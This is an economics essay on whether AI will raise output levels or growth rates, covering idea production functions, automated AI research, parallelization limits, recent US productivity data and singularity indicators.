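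All of these numbers may also be wrong for AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) points out that Oberfield and Raval's estimate describes traditional capital. An accountant can't hand a day's work to a lathe, however cheap, but might be able to hand it to an AI agent. Nordhaus did find an elasticity above one between information capital and other inputs, although for the equipment part of that capital it may have been below one since 2000.

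The elasticity also depends on how long people have had to adjust. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity between tasks is 0.3. The elasticity between capital and labour is higher, because firms respond to cheaper machines by giving them tasks that people used to do. A company that has had AI for a year may be unable to replace its reviewers with it, but after ten years the company may have redesigned its product to need less review.

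The most direct estimate for AI so far comes from Demirer and colleagues, who found an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage of software development and human effort at the next. This fits the weak-link view well, but it comes from a single industry. It also measures how well extra code replaces a human reviewer, so it doesn't cover cases where an agent does the reviewing too.

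When the elasticity is below one, an input that becomes much cheaper should take a smaller share of income, however widely people use it. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. This is good evidence that computing was a poor substitute for other inputs, but it is not conclusive, because the figures are for equipment and some of the spending may have moved to software. Nordhaus found that software and other intellectual property made up a growing share of the capital stock while the share of computers shrank.

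The same test currently gives the opposite result for AI. The leading developers' revenue has grown about fivefold a year while the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply, so AI is taking a rising share of income. With an elasticity below one, that share should eventually fall. But the income share of any new product rises at first as more people adopt it, and the share going to computers kept rising until about 2000, more than fifty years after calculation began to get cheaper at its modern pace.

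## Whether AI raises the level of output or its rate of growth

The 43% ceiling on what unlimited thinking can add to output holds only if everything else in the economy stays the same. But some of the extra thinking would go into research, which can improve the machines, materials and methods that limit output. Whether AI brings a one-off gain or permanently faster growth depends largely on how it affects the supply of new ideas.

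### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily and colleagues distinguish inventions like the light bulb, which brought a one-off gain, from those like the dynamo, which brought a longer boost. Their third class, "inventions of methods of invention", improves research itself and includes the compound microscope, the printing press, the corporate laboratory and the DNA sequencer. They conclude that generative AI belongs to both the second and third classes.

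To count as a dynamo, or general-purpose technology, AI has to spread widely, lead to further inventions and keep improving. Baily and colleagues found the evidence weakest on spread. The US Census Bureau reported that about 9% of firms used AI, while the consultancy McKinsey put it at 72%. The Census Bureau surveys mostly small firms and asks only about AI used to produce goods or services. McKinsey surveys mainly large companies and counts any use, including marketing. Both figures are now old, and in an August 2026 survey listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five American workers said AI did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor.

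The further inventions include coding assistants, AI built into office software, and robots that take instructions from language models. Some examples are weaker. JPMorgan Chase's contract-review software, for instance, which the bank said saved 360,000 hours, dates from 2017 or earlier, so it can't be evidence about today's generative AI.

The case for continuing improvement is much stronger. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. A $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, and a $299 chip performed 15.1 trillion in 2024. The price per operation fell about 21% a year, only half the average pace in Nordhaus's long series for computing.

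Baily and colleagues' case that AI is a microscope, a tool that helps with other research, mostly describes what AI could do. It can fill in missing parts of a telescope image, find patterns in huge collections of text, and replace some laboratory tests with simulations. The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana, can reportedly produce a paper for $15, but outside evaluators found that coding errors ruined five of its twelve proposed experiments. AI-related patents rose by about half from 2018 to 2019 and stayed at that level. This is poor evidence that AI is a microscope, because patents on AI measure research into AI rather than AI's help with other research, and because the rise came several years before ChatGPT.

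In early versions of their paper, Baily and colleagues cited a 2024 study by Toner-Rodgers, which reported that AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials. They dropped it after Toner-Rodgers's institution questioned whether it was true, and they had no comparable measurement to replace it. The recent wave of solved mathematics problems is better evidence that AI can speed up research, at least in mathematics.

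### Why ten times the research may only double technology

Economists describe the supply of new ideas with an idea production function. A common version is:

growth rate of technology = θ × S^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

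If β is zero, a permanent doubling of research effort permanently doubles the growth rate. Some early growth models assumed this, and in them a microscope permanently raises the growth rate. If β is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder, and research effort has to keep rising to keep the growth rate constant.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that β is about 3 for the American economy as a whole, which means research effort must grow three times as fast as technology. For computer chips, they estimated only about 0.2. Doubling chip density took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but density had risen so much that difficulty grew slowly relative to progress. The economy-wide figure relies on productivity statistics, so if those miss some of the benefits of new ideas, the true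 β is lower than the estimate.

In an economy where β is 3, λ is 1 and technology grows 1% a year, research effort must grow 3% a year. If AI multiplies research effort by ten once, and effort then resumes growing 3% a year, technology growth jumps to 10% a year. It returns to 1% only when A³ is ten times as high as it would have been without AI, which leaves technology at 2.15 times its old path (the cube root of ten).

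| Years after the jump | Growth of technology per year | Technology relative to old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.49 |
| 25 | 1.7% | 1.79 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.05% | 2.12 |
| Eventually | 1% | 2.15 |

This is a level effect equal to about 77 years of progress at the old rate, and growth is still three times its old pace after a decade.

With β at 3, a single improvement in research methods raises productivity growth only temporarily, like the light bulb, though the effect takes decades to fade. Growth stays high only if the methods keep improving. Baily and colleagues, by contrast, credit the microscope with a "sustained increase in productivity growth".

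So far, the measured gains for most scientists are much smaller than tenfold. The time savings in the Codreanu survey are roughly equivalent to a 15% increase in research effort. If permanent, that increase would eventually raise the level of technology by only about 5%.

### When output pays for more researchers

Growth stays higher only if research effort keeps growing at a higher rate. The number of human researchers can't outgrow the population forever. If the population grows 1% a year and β is 3, technology eventually grows only 0.33% a year.

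A richer economy can build more machines, though, and if those machines do research, growth pays for more research, which adds to growth. Let m be the share of research that machines do, and let their number rise in line with output. If output grows as fast as population (n) and technology (g) combined, research effort grows at n + m × g. Steady growth requires this to equal β × g, so:

g = n ÷ (β − m)

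This assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between human and machine researchers. A higher machine share raises growth permanently, though not by much on its own. The last column of the table adds the assumption that the same spending buys 10% more machine research every year.

| Share of research done by machines | Growth if machines rise with output | Growth if they also get 10% cheaper to use each year |
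|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 26% | 0.36% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 0.40% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 0.50% | 5.5% |

The price of a fixed level of AI performance is currently falling much faster than 10% a year, but growth stays at the rates in the last column only if the improvement continues indefinitely. The long-run growth rate also keeps rising as long as the machine share does.

With β at 0.2, as for chips, the formula breaks down once machines do 20% of the research, because growth then has no steady rate and accelerates without limit. With β at 3, growth can't accelerate this way while people are still needed to make goods. If machines also made the goods, growth could accelerate even with a high β.

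The quickest version of this loop is in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes it in two steps. Better AI expands the research workforce, and that workforce builds still better AI. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so the second step can happen before new factories are built. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts that full automation would soon supply many times more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers.

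Progress may not keep accelerating even if the number of researchers keeps growing. In this loop the number of researchers is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). That rate rises as A grows if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* states the same condition in terms of whether returns to research are above or below one. The economy-wide β of 3 suggests a slowdown, while the chip estimate of 0.2 suggests explosive growth. Algorithms may be more like chips, but neither estimate was made for algorithms.

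Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes an economists' argument that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The argument assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between researchers and computing, which gives a ceiling of 2⁵, or 32, if both have equal weight. A 30-fold speed-up would still fit three decades of software progress into a year, so this ceiling is much better evidence against infinite growth than against a break.

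### How much of AI research AI does

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude was in charge of the work under human supervision. Anthropic's own models rated the work, using a scale that builds on Epoch AI's June proposal for tracking research automation.

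Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it wants outside evaluators to monitor such figures, which would help because a model's estimate of its own contribution may be too high. It is also unclear how much total research rose. The total grew 35% if people led as much work as before and Claude's share was all extra, but it didn't grow at all if Claude took over work that people used to lead and they did no other work instead.

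*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for how much a partial share can achieve. If AI can do a fraction α of research tasks and people move to the others, then even with unlimited computing, research capacity can rise at most by:

1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, automating 26% of tasks raises capacity at most 1.8-fold. The limit is fourfold if half of tasks are automated, 100-fold at 90% and 10,000-fold at 99%. Most of the possible gain comes from the last tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. AI that leads a task under supervision has not fully automated it, so 1.8 is a generous upper limit for Anthropic's 26%, unless AI also speeds up the work that people lead.

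AI is apparently speeding up AI development at Anthropic. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, which would mean AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

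That is close to the most that unlimited machine work on 26% of tasks could achieve, so help with the other 74% is probably important too. Globaia's summary of the same assessment also attributes the speed-up mainly to AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

The estimate could be far off. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

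Even a real doubling could be temporary, and a year of data is too little to show whether the pace will hold as the easy improvements run out.

AI research is also a tiny part of all research. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on what share of the field's tasks AI does, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. A 26% share in writing and testing software therefore implies little about AI's effect on cancer research, where the remaining tasks include slow experiments on living things.

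### A million researchers at once

Twice as many researchers make twice as much progress only if they can all do useful work at the same time. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that models of automated research have ignored this limit. Duplicating a factory doubles the number of robots made, but duplicating a research team doesn't double the number of new algorithms if both teams invent the same ones.

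Standard models allow for duplication by setting λ below one. With λ at 0.5, the tenfold increase in effort counts as only 3.2-fold, and technology ends up at 1.47 times the level on its old path instead of 2.15 times. But λ is the same at every scale, so enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in an afternoon. Trammell considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and try again.

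Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and putting the results together. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because it would let engineers test many changes at once. So would software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The scarcer input, researchers or parallelization technology, limits progress.

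Suppose a field has 1% of the researchers it could usefully employ. Each year, the number of researchers grows tenfold, while better tools double the number the field can use. After just under three years, the field has more researchers than it can use, and useful effort then only doubles each year.

If the tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, automated research takes off just as in the standard models. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, it takes off later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but not indefinitely. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than the limit set by the tools, so historical growth rates contain little information about that limit.

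Some steps in AI research have to wait for earlier ones. If an experiment takes three months and its result determines the next experiment, researchers can run only four rounds a year, whether there are a hundred of them or a million. More computing power lets them run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one.

Coordination is already a problem at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week, or the whole week if the agents produced twice as much. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor agents, an early example of the technology Trammell has in mind.

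One reply is that AI researchers will be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy of a model can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and can immediately read their code and experiment logs. Trammell accepts this and expects a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But that increase only raises the limit, and a population that keeps multiplying could reach the new one.

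AI could also speed up research without adding researchers. Trammell notes that each copy of a model could develop better judgement about which experiments to run, and that models won't leave to start a competitor. Developers may be able to make future models more varied, so that copies no longer share blind spots. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

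Faster thinking would help as well. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights come one after another, so extra agents don't help produce them, but an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in a few days. The claim about extra agents seems too strong. When nobody knows which of a thousand approaches will work, a thousand agents can try them all at once and succeed sooner. OpenAI's mathematics release in October 2026 benefited from this kind of parallel work, since its model attempted thousands of independent problems. However, successive improvements to a model often depend on one another, and faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run.

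Trammell's limit applies only to research. Robots that build more robots can raise output by repeating the same work, provided they have the materials and energy. Growth could therefore speed up through physical production even if automated research reached its limit.

Nobody has a good estimate of that ceiling. Trammell suggests estimating it by giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed length of time. The group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show how many agents the problem can use. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that number can rise.

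## What national productivity figures show so far

Faster research at a few AI companies would take years to raise national output. But American output per hour has grown faster since early 2023 than it did in the 2010s, and economists disagree over whether AI is responsible. Some attribute the faster growth to the first returns on years of investment in AI. Others think firms kept too many workers during the pandemic and have needed few new ones since.

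### Growth since 2019

The table shows growth in output per hour at nonfarm businesses. The first number in each cell is growth since the previous quarter at an annual rate, and the number in brackets is growth over the year. Most of the data come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6%, then raised its estimate to 4.9%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026).

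| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% (3.3%) | −0.9% (2.0%) | 0.8% (2.9%) |
| Second | 3.7% (3.2%) | 4.2% (2.1%) | 2.1% (2.4%) |
| Third | 3.7% (2.9%) | 5.2% (2.5%) | 4.9% (2.4%) |
| Fourth | 1.4% (2.3%) | 1.6% (2.5%) | – |
| Whole year | 3.0% | 2.1% | – |

In all three years, productivity growth was lowest in the first quarter and highest or tied for highest in the third. The bureau seasonally adjusts its figures, so this pattern suggests that the adjustment is incomplete, though three years could be a coincidence. If so, the 4.9% would be fairly normal for a third quarter, since the previous two third quarters averaged about 4.5%. Year-over-year growth, which avoids this problem, has stayed between 2.0% and 2.9% since the start of 2025, below the 3.3% of early 2024.

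The pandemic makes earlier years hard to interpret. Output per hour grew 1.9% in 2019 and averaged about 2.0% a year from 2020 to 2023, but total factor productivity rose 3.9% in 2021 and fell 1.1% in 2022, according to *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a page in the Federal Reserve database FRED. Comparing whole business cycles is safer. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives average growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the 2007–19 cycle. Recent growth is therefore faster than in the previous cycle but close to the average since 1947, which is 2.1%.

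Nearly all of the rise in productivity growth above its 2010s rate came after early 2023. The bureau's index implies growth of about 1.6% a year from the end of 2019 to the first quarter of 2023, and about 2.9% a year from then to the third quarter of 2026. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the timing fits an effect of AI suspiciously well.

However, the size of the productivity gain doesn't fit AI use well. By the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was almost 5% higher than it would have been with growth of 1.5% a year since early 2023. The 5.4% time saving that American chatbot users reported would raise their output by 5.7% if they used all the saved time productively. For chatbots to account for the whole gain at that rate, their users would have to work more than four fifths of all hours in the economy. Agents may save more time than chatbots, but year-over-year growth was fastest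 in early 2024, before most developers had a coding agent.

### Capital, skills and TFP

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) splits growth in output per hour into contributions from capital per hour, labour composition and TFP. The table gives these contributions in percentage points a year for private nonfarm businesses. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

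| | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per hour | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Labour composition | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Output per hour | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The first two columns each cover part of the 1995–2004 computer surge, but they also include several years of slower growth, so they understate the surge.

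Output per hour grew 0.7 percentage points a year faster in 2019–25 than in 2007–19. About 0.4 points of that came from total factor productivity (TFP) and 0.2 from capital. During the computer surge, as the bureau dates it, TFP added 1.0 points and capital 0.6. TFP and capital contributed in similar proportions in both periods, but the recent gain is less than half as large.

Computers contributed far more to productivity growth in the 1990s than in 2024. The services that businesses got from computers and related equipment grew 28.6% a year in the 1990s, but 5.0% in 2024. Information-processing equipment of all kinds added 0.5 points a year to growth in output per hour in the 1990s and 0.1 points in 2024. The contribution from software and other intellectual property, apart from research and development, rose from 0.2 points to 0.4.

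Equipment and software together therefore contributed about 0.5 of the 3.0 percentage points of growth in 2024. That figure includes office laptops and payroll programs, so AI's contribution must have been smaller.

Spending on data centres affects GDP sooner than it affects these contributions. GDP includes the cost of a new data centre during construction, but the centre counts as productive capital only gradually, over the years firms use it. The boom may therefore show up more clearly in later figures. The bureau's preliminary estimate for 2025 puts capital's contribution slightly lower than in 2024, but it uses only six broad kinds of asset instead of the usual 90.

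### Did the returns begin in 2025?

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025. He argued that the country was entering the rising part of the J-curve, when its earlier investment in AI begins to produce returns.

The official figure for productivity growth in 2025 is now 2.1%, well below the 3.0% of 2024. But these are annual averages, which depend heavily on how fast output per hour was rising the year before. Measured from fourth quarter to fourth quarter, growth rose slightly, from 2.3% in 2024 to 2.5% in 2025. Using the first official estimate for the end of 2025, the fourth-quarter measure would have been about 2.8%. If Brynjolfsson was using that measure, his 2.7% was reasonable at the time and needs only a small correction.

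Revisions to the productivity figures have gone in both directions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised measured productivity. Haver Analytics' *Productivity Growth* (2026) reports that the bureau then cut productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 from 2.8% to 1.8%, because output had grown 1.5% rather than 2.6%. That estimate has since fallen to 1.6%. In 2026 the bureau raised its estimate for the second quarter by 0.7 points and for the third by 1.3. A typical revision is about as large as the whole improvement economists are trying to explain.

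Productivity grew at an annualised rate of 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and, as first reported, 1.4% in the second, which seemed to weaken Brynjolfsson's case. The research arm of a job-search company, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), gave more weight to how long output had been growing faster than hours worked. It saw an "emerging structural shift" over the past two years, possibly through greater efficiency or better use of existing staff. The strong third quarter supports this reading a little, but year-on-year growth was 2.4% in both the second and third quarters, so the underlying pace hardly changed.

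Data on total factor productivity (TFP) are a bigger problem for Brynjolfsson's dates. Returns on uncounted investment should appear as extra TFP, yet TFP growth fell from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. If the returns have begun, they probably began before 2025, when far fewer firms had made the investment.

### Fewer new workers for the same growth

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies offers a different explanation in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He argues that firms kept workers through 2020 and 2021 because they expected a rebound, which was slow to come, and have since let that surplus shrink. In his account, output per hour rose because firms needed fewer hours, and the effect will end once the surplus is gone.

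Luck's main evidence is that output growth has not sped up. Compared with 2013–19, labour input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly, while output has grown at nearly its old pace. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year, up from the usual 3%. Luck thinks the present looks more like the recovery after the 2008 financial crisis, when firms produced more without hiring.

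Slow output growth is weak evidence against a technology boom when there are few extra workers. Hours grew 1.7% a year in the 1990s and 0.4% in 2025. If hours had grown 1.7% in 2025 and output per hour had still risen 2.2%, output would have grown about 3.9%, almost exactly the average for the 1990s. (Luck also describes hours as falling, but the official figures are closer to flat, with a fall of 0.1% in 2024 and a rise of 0.4% in 2025.)

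But a shortage of workers alone can't explain the pattern. Capital makes up about 40% of business costs. If hours grew 1.3 points more slowly and investment carried on as before, each worker would have more equipment, so output per hour would grow about 0.5 points faster, but total output would still grow about 0.8 points more slowly. That slowdown didn't happen, so firms must have found some other way to get more from each hour.

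One possibility is that firms started with surplus staff. Labour growth ran 1.3 points below its old pace for three years, a shortfall of about 4%, so firms would have needed to start with roughly 4% more labour than they had work for. That is plausible after a pandemic, but it becomes less plausible the longer fast productivity growth lasts, because a firm can run down a surplus only once. Output per hour was still growing 2.4% a year in late 2026.

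People may also be working harder, or using equipment that used to stand idle. When customers return to a half-empty restaurant, its output per hour rises without any new technology, but only until the tables are full. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes an estimate of TFP that removes this effect. Luck reports that this adjusted TFP grew only 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5%.

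This estimate of no technical progress is the strongest single number against an AI boom. If capital and skills contributed about 1.3 points, as they did in 2025, then fuller use of people and machines contributed about 1.1, which can't continue for many years. But the estimate covers only one year, and it relies on indirect signs of effort because nobody can observe effort directly. If it is half a point too low, technical progress was close to its average pace in the 2010s.

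### Do industries that use AI grow faster?

Luck tested whether the industries most exposed to AI improved most, as they should have if AI were behind the national figures. None of the six measures of exposure, one of which draws on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries slowed their growth in hours after 2022 or which sped up their productivity growth through 2024. The industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021 slowed their growth in hours the most, even after Luck controlled for AI exposure.

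The result for surplus labour could partly be an artefact. Suppose an industry uses 100 hours every year, but a survey wrongly records 103 in 2021. The industry will appear to have kept three surplus hours and then cut them. Any industry with unusually high recorded hours in 2021 would tend to show slower growth in hours afterwards, even if it had kept no surplus workers.

The negative result for AI is more convincing for the period it covers. Luck notes that it rules out only effects big enough to move whole industries by 2024, not large effects at individual firms. Official industry figures are consistent with this result. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) reports that TFP rose in 13 of 21 industries in 2024. The largest gains were in retail and in farming, forestry and fishing, which are not industries where chatbots would have obvious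 effects.

The industry figures end in 2024, before the spread of agents that work through long tasks. In the third quarter of 2025, The Productivity Institute still described AI adoption as limited but rising, especially at large firms. The figures can therefore show that AI did not start the faster growth, but not whether it has helped to sustain it.

Workers' pay gives no clearer evidence. Labour's share of business output, which might be expected to fall if machines were replacing people, dropped to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of the fall over that year came from rising prices. Businesses' output prices rose 5.0%, while labour cost per unit of output rose 1.4%, so labour's share shrank by about 3.4%. If output per hour had grown at the 1.5% rate of the previous business cycle instead of 2.2%, the share would still have shrunk by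 about 2.8%.

In February 2026 the US Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts federal budgets, included a boost from AI in its productivity forecast for the first time. It estimates that a change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth changes the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. Luck calculates that the government would have to borrow another $2.2 trillion if the labour-driven part of the recent productivity gain disappeared. That amount corresponds to about 0.7 percentage points of annual growth, roughly the gap in productivity growth between this business cycle and the last.

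### What the statistics miss

The figures may omit some of AI's output. Epoch AI estimates that they miss income at the chip designer Nvidia worth about 0.3 percentage points of American GDP growth a year. Nvidia designs its chips mainly in the United States and has them made mostly in Taiwan. When a finished chip enters the country, the accounts can subtract its full price as an import, including the value of the design, unless they credit the design to the United States elsewhere.

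Nonfarm businesses produce about 76% of GDP, so a gap of 0.3 points in GDP growth would be about 0.4 points of growth in their output. Adding it would raise productivity growth over the latest year from 2.4% to about 2.8%, enough to change whether recent growth counts as ordinary. The increase would be little evidence of AI's usefulness, because the missing income comes from selling the chips, whether or not the firms that buy them get more done.

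Official matched-model price indices for software mostly miss the gains from better AI models, so they understate how much AI customers are buying. For most business purchases, this shifts measured productivity between industries without changing the national total. If a law firm buys better AI than the statistics record, the AI company's output and the law firm's purchases both look too small, which makes the law firm's productivity look too high by the same amount.

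Consumer purchases of AI services affect total GDP. Zhu's quality-adjusted price index fell faster than the matched-model index, by 0.44 a year in logs. If consumers spent 0.1% of GDP on AI services, using the slower rate would understate annual growth by about 0.04 percentage points. Consumer spending would have to be several times larger for this error to matter.

GDP captures even less of the value of free services. Asking a free chatbot to explain a tax form adds nothing to GDP, apart from any advertising the company sells, and lowers GDP if the user would otherwise have paid an accountant, even though the user is better off. But the internet also provided free search, maps and encyclopedias during the years of weak productivity growth after 2005, so uncounted benefits would make current growth look too slow only if they have increased.

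Other errors make productivity look better than it is. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* points out that benchmark employment data may leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If such workers had supplied 0.5% of all hours and dropped out of the records in one year, measured productivity growth would be about 0.5 points too high that year, because the accounts would still include their output. An error of that size could offset the whole Nvidia gap.

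Data-centre construction might also inflate the figures. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a commentary from an Australian fund manager, argues that much of recent GDP growth comes from AI investment that needs little labour. If 1% of the country's working hours moved from ordinary businesses to a construction and equipment boom that produced twice as much value per hour, national output per hour would rise by about 1%, even though no business had become more efficient. It would fall back when the boom ended.

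Imports limit this effect. When a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP rises by only $4 billion. Commentators who count the spending without subtracting the imports can therefore attribute far too much GDP growth to AI investment. The remaining $4 billion raises national output per hour only if the workers who produce it add more value per hour than the average worker, which is more likely for a chip designer than for an electrician wiring the building.

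## Tests that could tell a break from a continuing trend

American productivity growth since 2019 fits several explanations, partly because economists could adjust their explanations to figures they had already seen. A fairer test is to write down in advance what a break would look like and then wait for the data. William Nordhaus listed such signs for the most extreme kind of break, and researchers at Stanford now update a similar list every month.

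### Nordhaus's six indicators

Nordhaus calls growth that accelerates without limit a "singularity", and counts it as having arrived when the economy grows more than 20% a year. In the model behind the tests, a singularity occurs if computers and software can easily replace other inputs. The table lists six signs of it. The verdicts are based on US data up to about 2015, though the paper was not published in a journal until 2021.

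| Indicator | Why it would point to a singularity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Firms can keep replacing workers as machines improve | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Fast-improving machines account for more and more of output | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Income moves from workers to the owners of machines | Positive, but about 100 years away |
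| Accelerating rise in capital per unit of output | Information capital, adjusted for quality, outgrows everything else | Negative |
| Rising information share of capital | Computers and software replace other equipment | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Faster TFP growth outside the technology industry | Unmeasured gains in computing would show up in the firms that use it | Negative |

The last test addresses a common complaint from Silicon Valley that statisticians overlook most of what the technology industry produces. Nordhaus found no broad rise in TFP growth outside that industry through 2014. The test works only for technology that businesses buy, so it can't detect uncounted benefits that go straight to consumers.

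Rising productivity growth is the most important of the six predictions, but Nordhaus considers it weak evidence of the cause, because many other things could also speed up growth. The predicted rise had not happened. American TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14.

The capital share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time the capital share passes 80%, which at that pace would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus warned that some of the rise might come from housing or measurement errors. A decade later, the forecast has hardly changed. The capital share was 47.2% in the second quarter of 2026, and at 0.47 points a year it would reach 80% in about 70 years.

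The theory predicts acceleration, so a straight-line projection is an odd way to date a singularity. With the simulation's elasticity of 1.25, capital's share rises from 47% to 80% when the effective amount of capital per worker grows about 1,800-fold. That takes 79 years at 10% annual growth, but only 18 at 50%. The slow drift of the past is therefore a poor guide to the date if machines start improving much faster. It is still fair evidence that no such acceleration had begun by 2015, which is enough to support Nordhaus's conclusion that "the Singularity is not near".

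### The Transformation Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) builds on this list. Its Transformation Tracker follows 12 indicators of "transformation", meaning an economic change at least as big as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests (productivity growth, the capital share and the information share of capital). It drops the elasticity and uncounted output because up-to-date estimates are hard to maintain, though the lab hopes to add uncounted output. It also drops capital per unit of output, which could rise if companies build a lot of computing capacity before that capacity raises output, but could eventually fall if each unit of capital produces far more.

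One of the additions is the "network-adjusted private capital share", the fraction of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain. Suppose a factory sells a device for $100, paying $20 in wages and $50 for parts, with $30 left for its owners. If 60% of the spending on parts goes to owners of capital further up the chain, capital's total share is $30 plus $30, or 60% of the price. At 100%, machines could make more machines without any paid human work. The lab tracks this share for electronics, as well as the highest share in any industry.

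To judge whether an indicator has moved unusually far, the lab first fits a straight line to its history, typically from 1997 to 2019. The model also accounts for the way one unusually high value tends to follow another. The lab converts shares to log odds so that a simulated share stays between zero and 100%. It then generates many artificial histories from the model and fits a new line to each, which shows how uncertain the original line is. From each new line, it simulates values after 2019. Finally, it compares the latest one-year average of the real data with the simulated range.

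A value at or below the 20th percentile of the range counts as contradictory evidence, and a value between the 20th and 80th percentiles counts as neutral. A value from the 80th percentile up to the 95th is mild evidence, and a value at or above the 95th is strong evidence. The table shows the results from 1 July 2026.

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
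| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity and TFP; the two network-adjusted capital shares; primary energy consumption |
| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The May results in its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) were almost the same, with three mild indicators instead of four.

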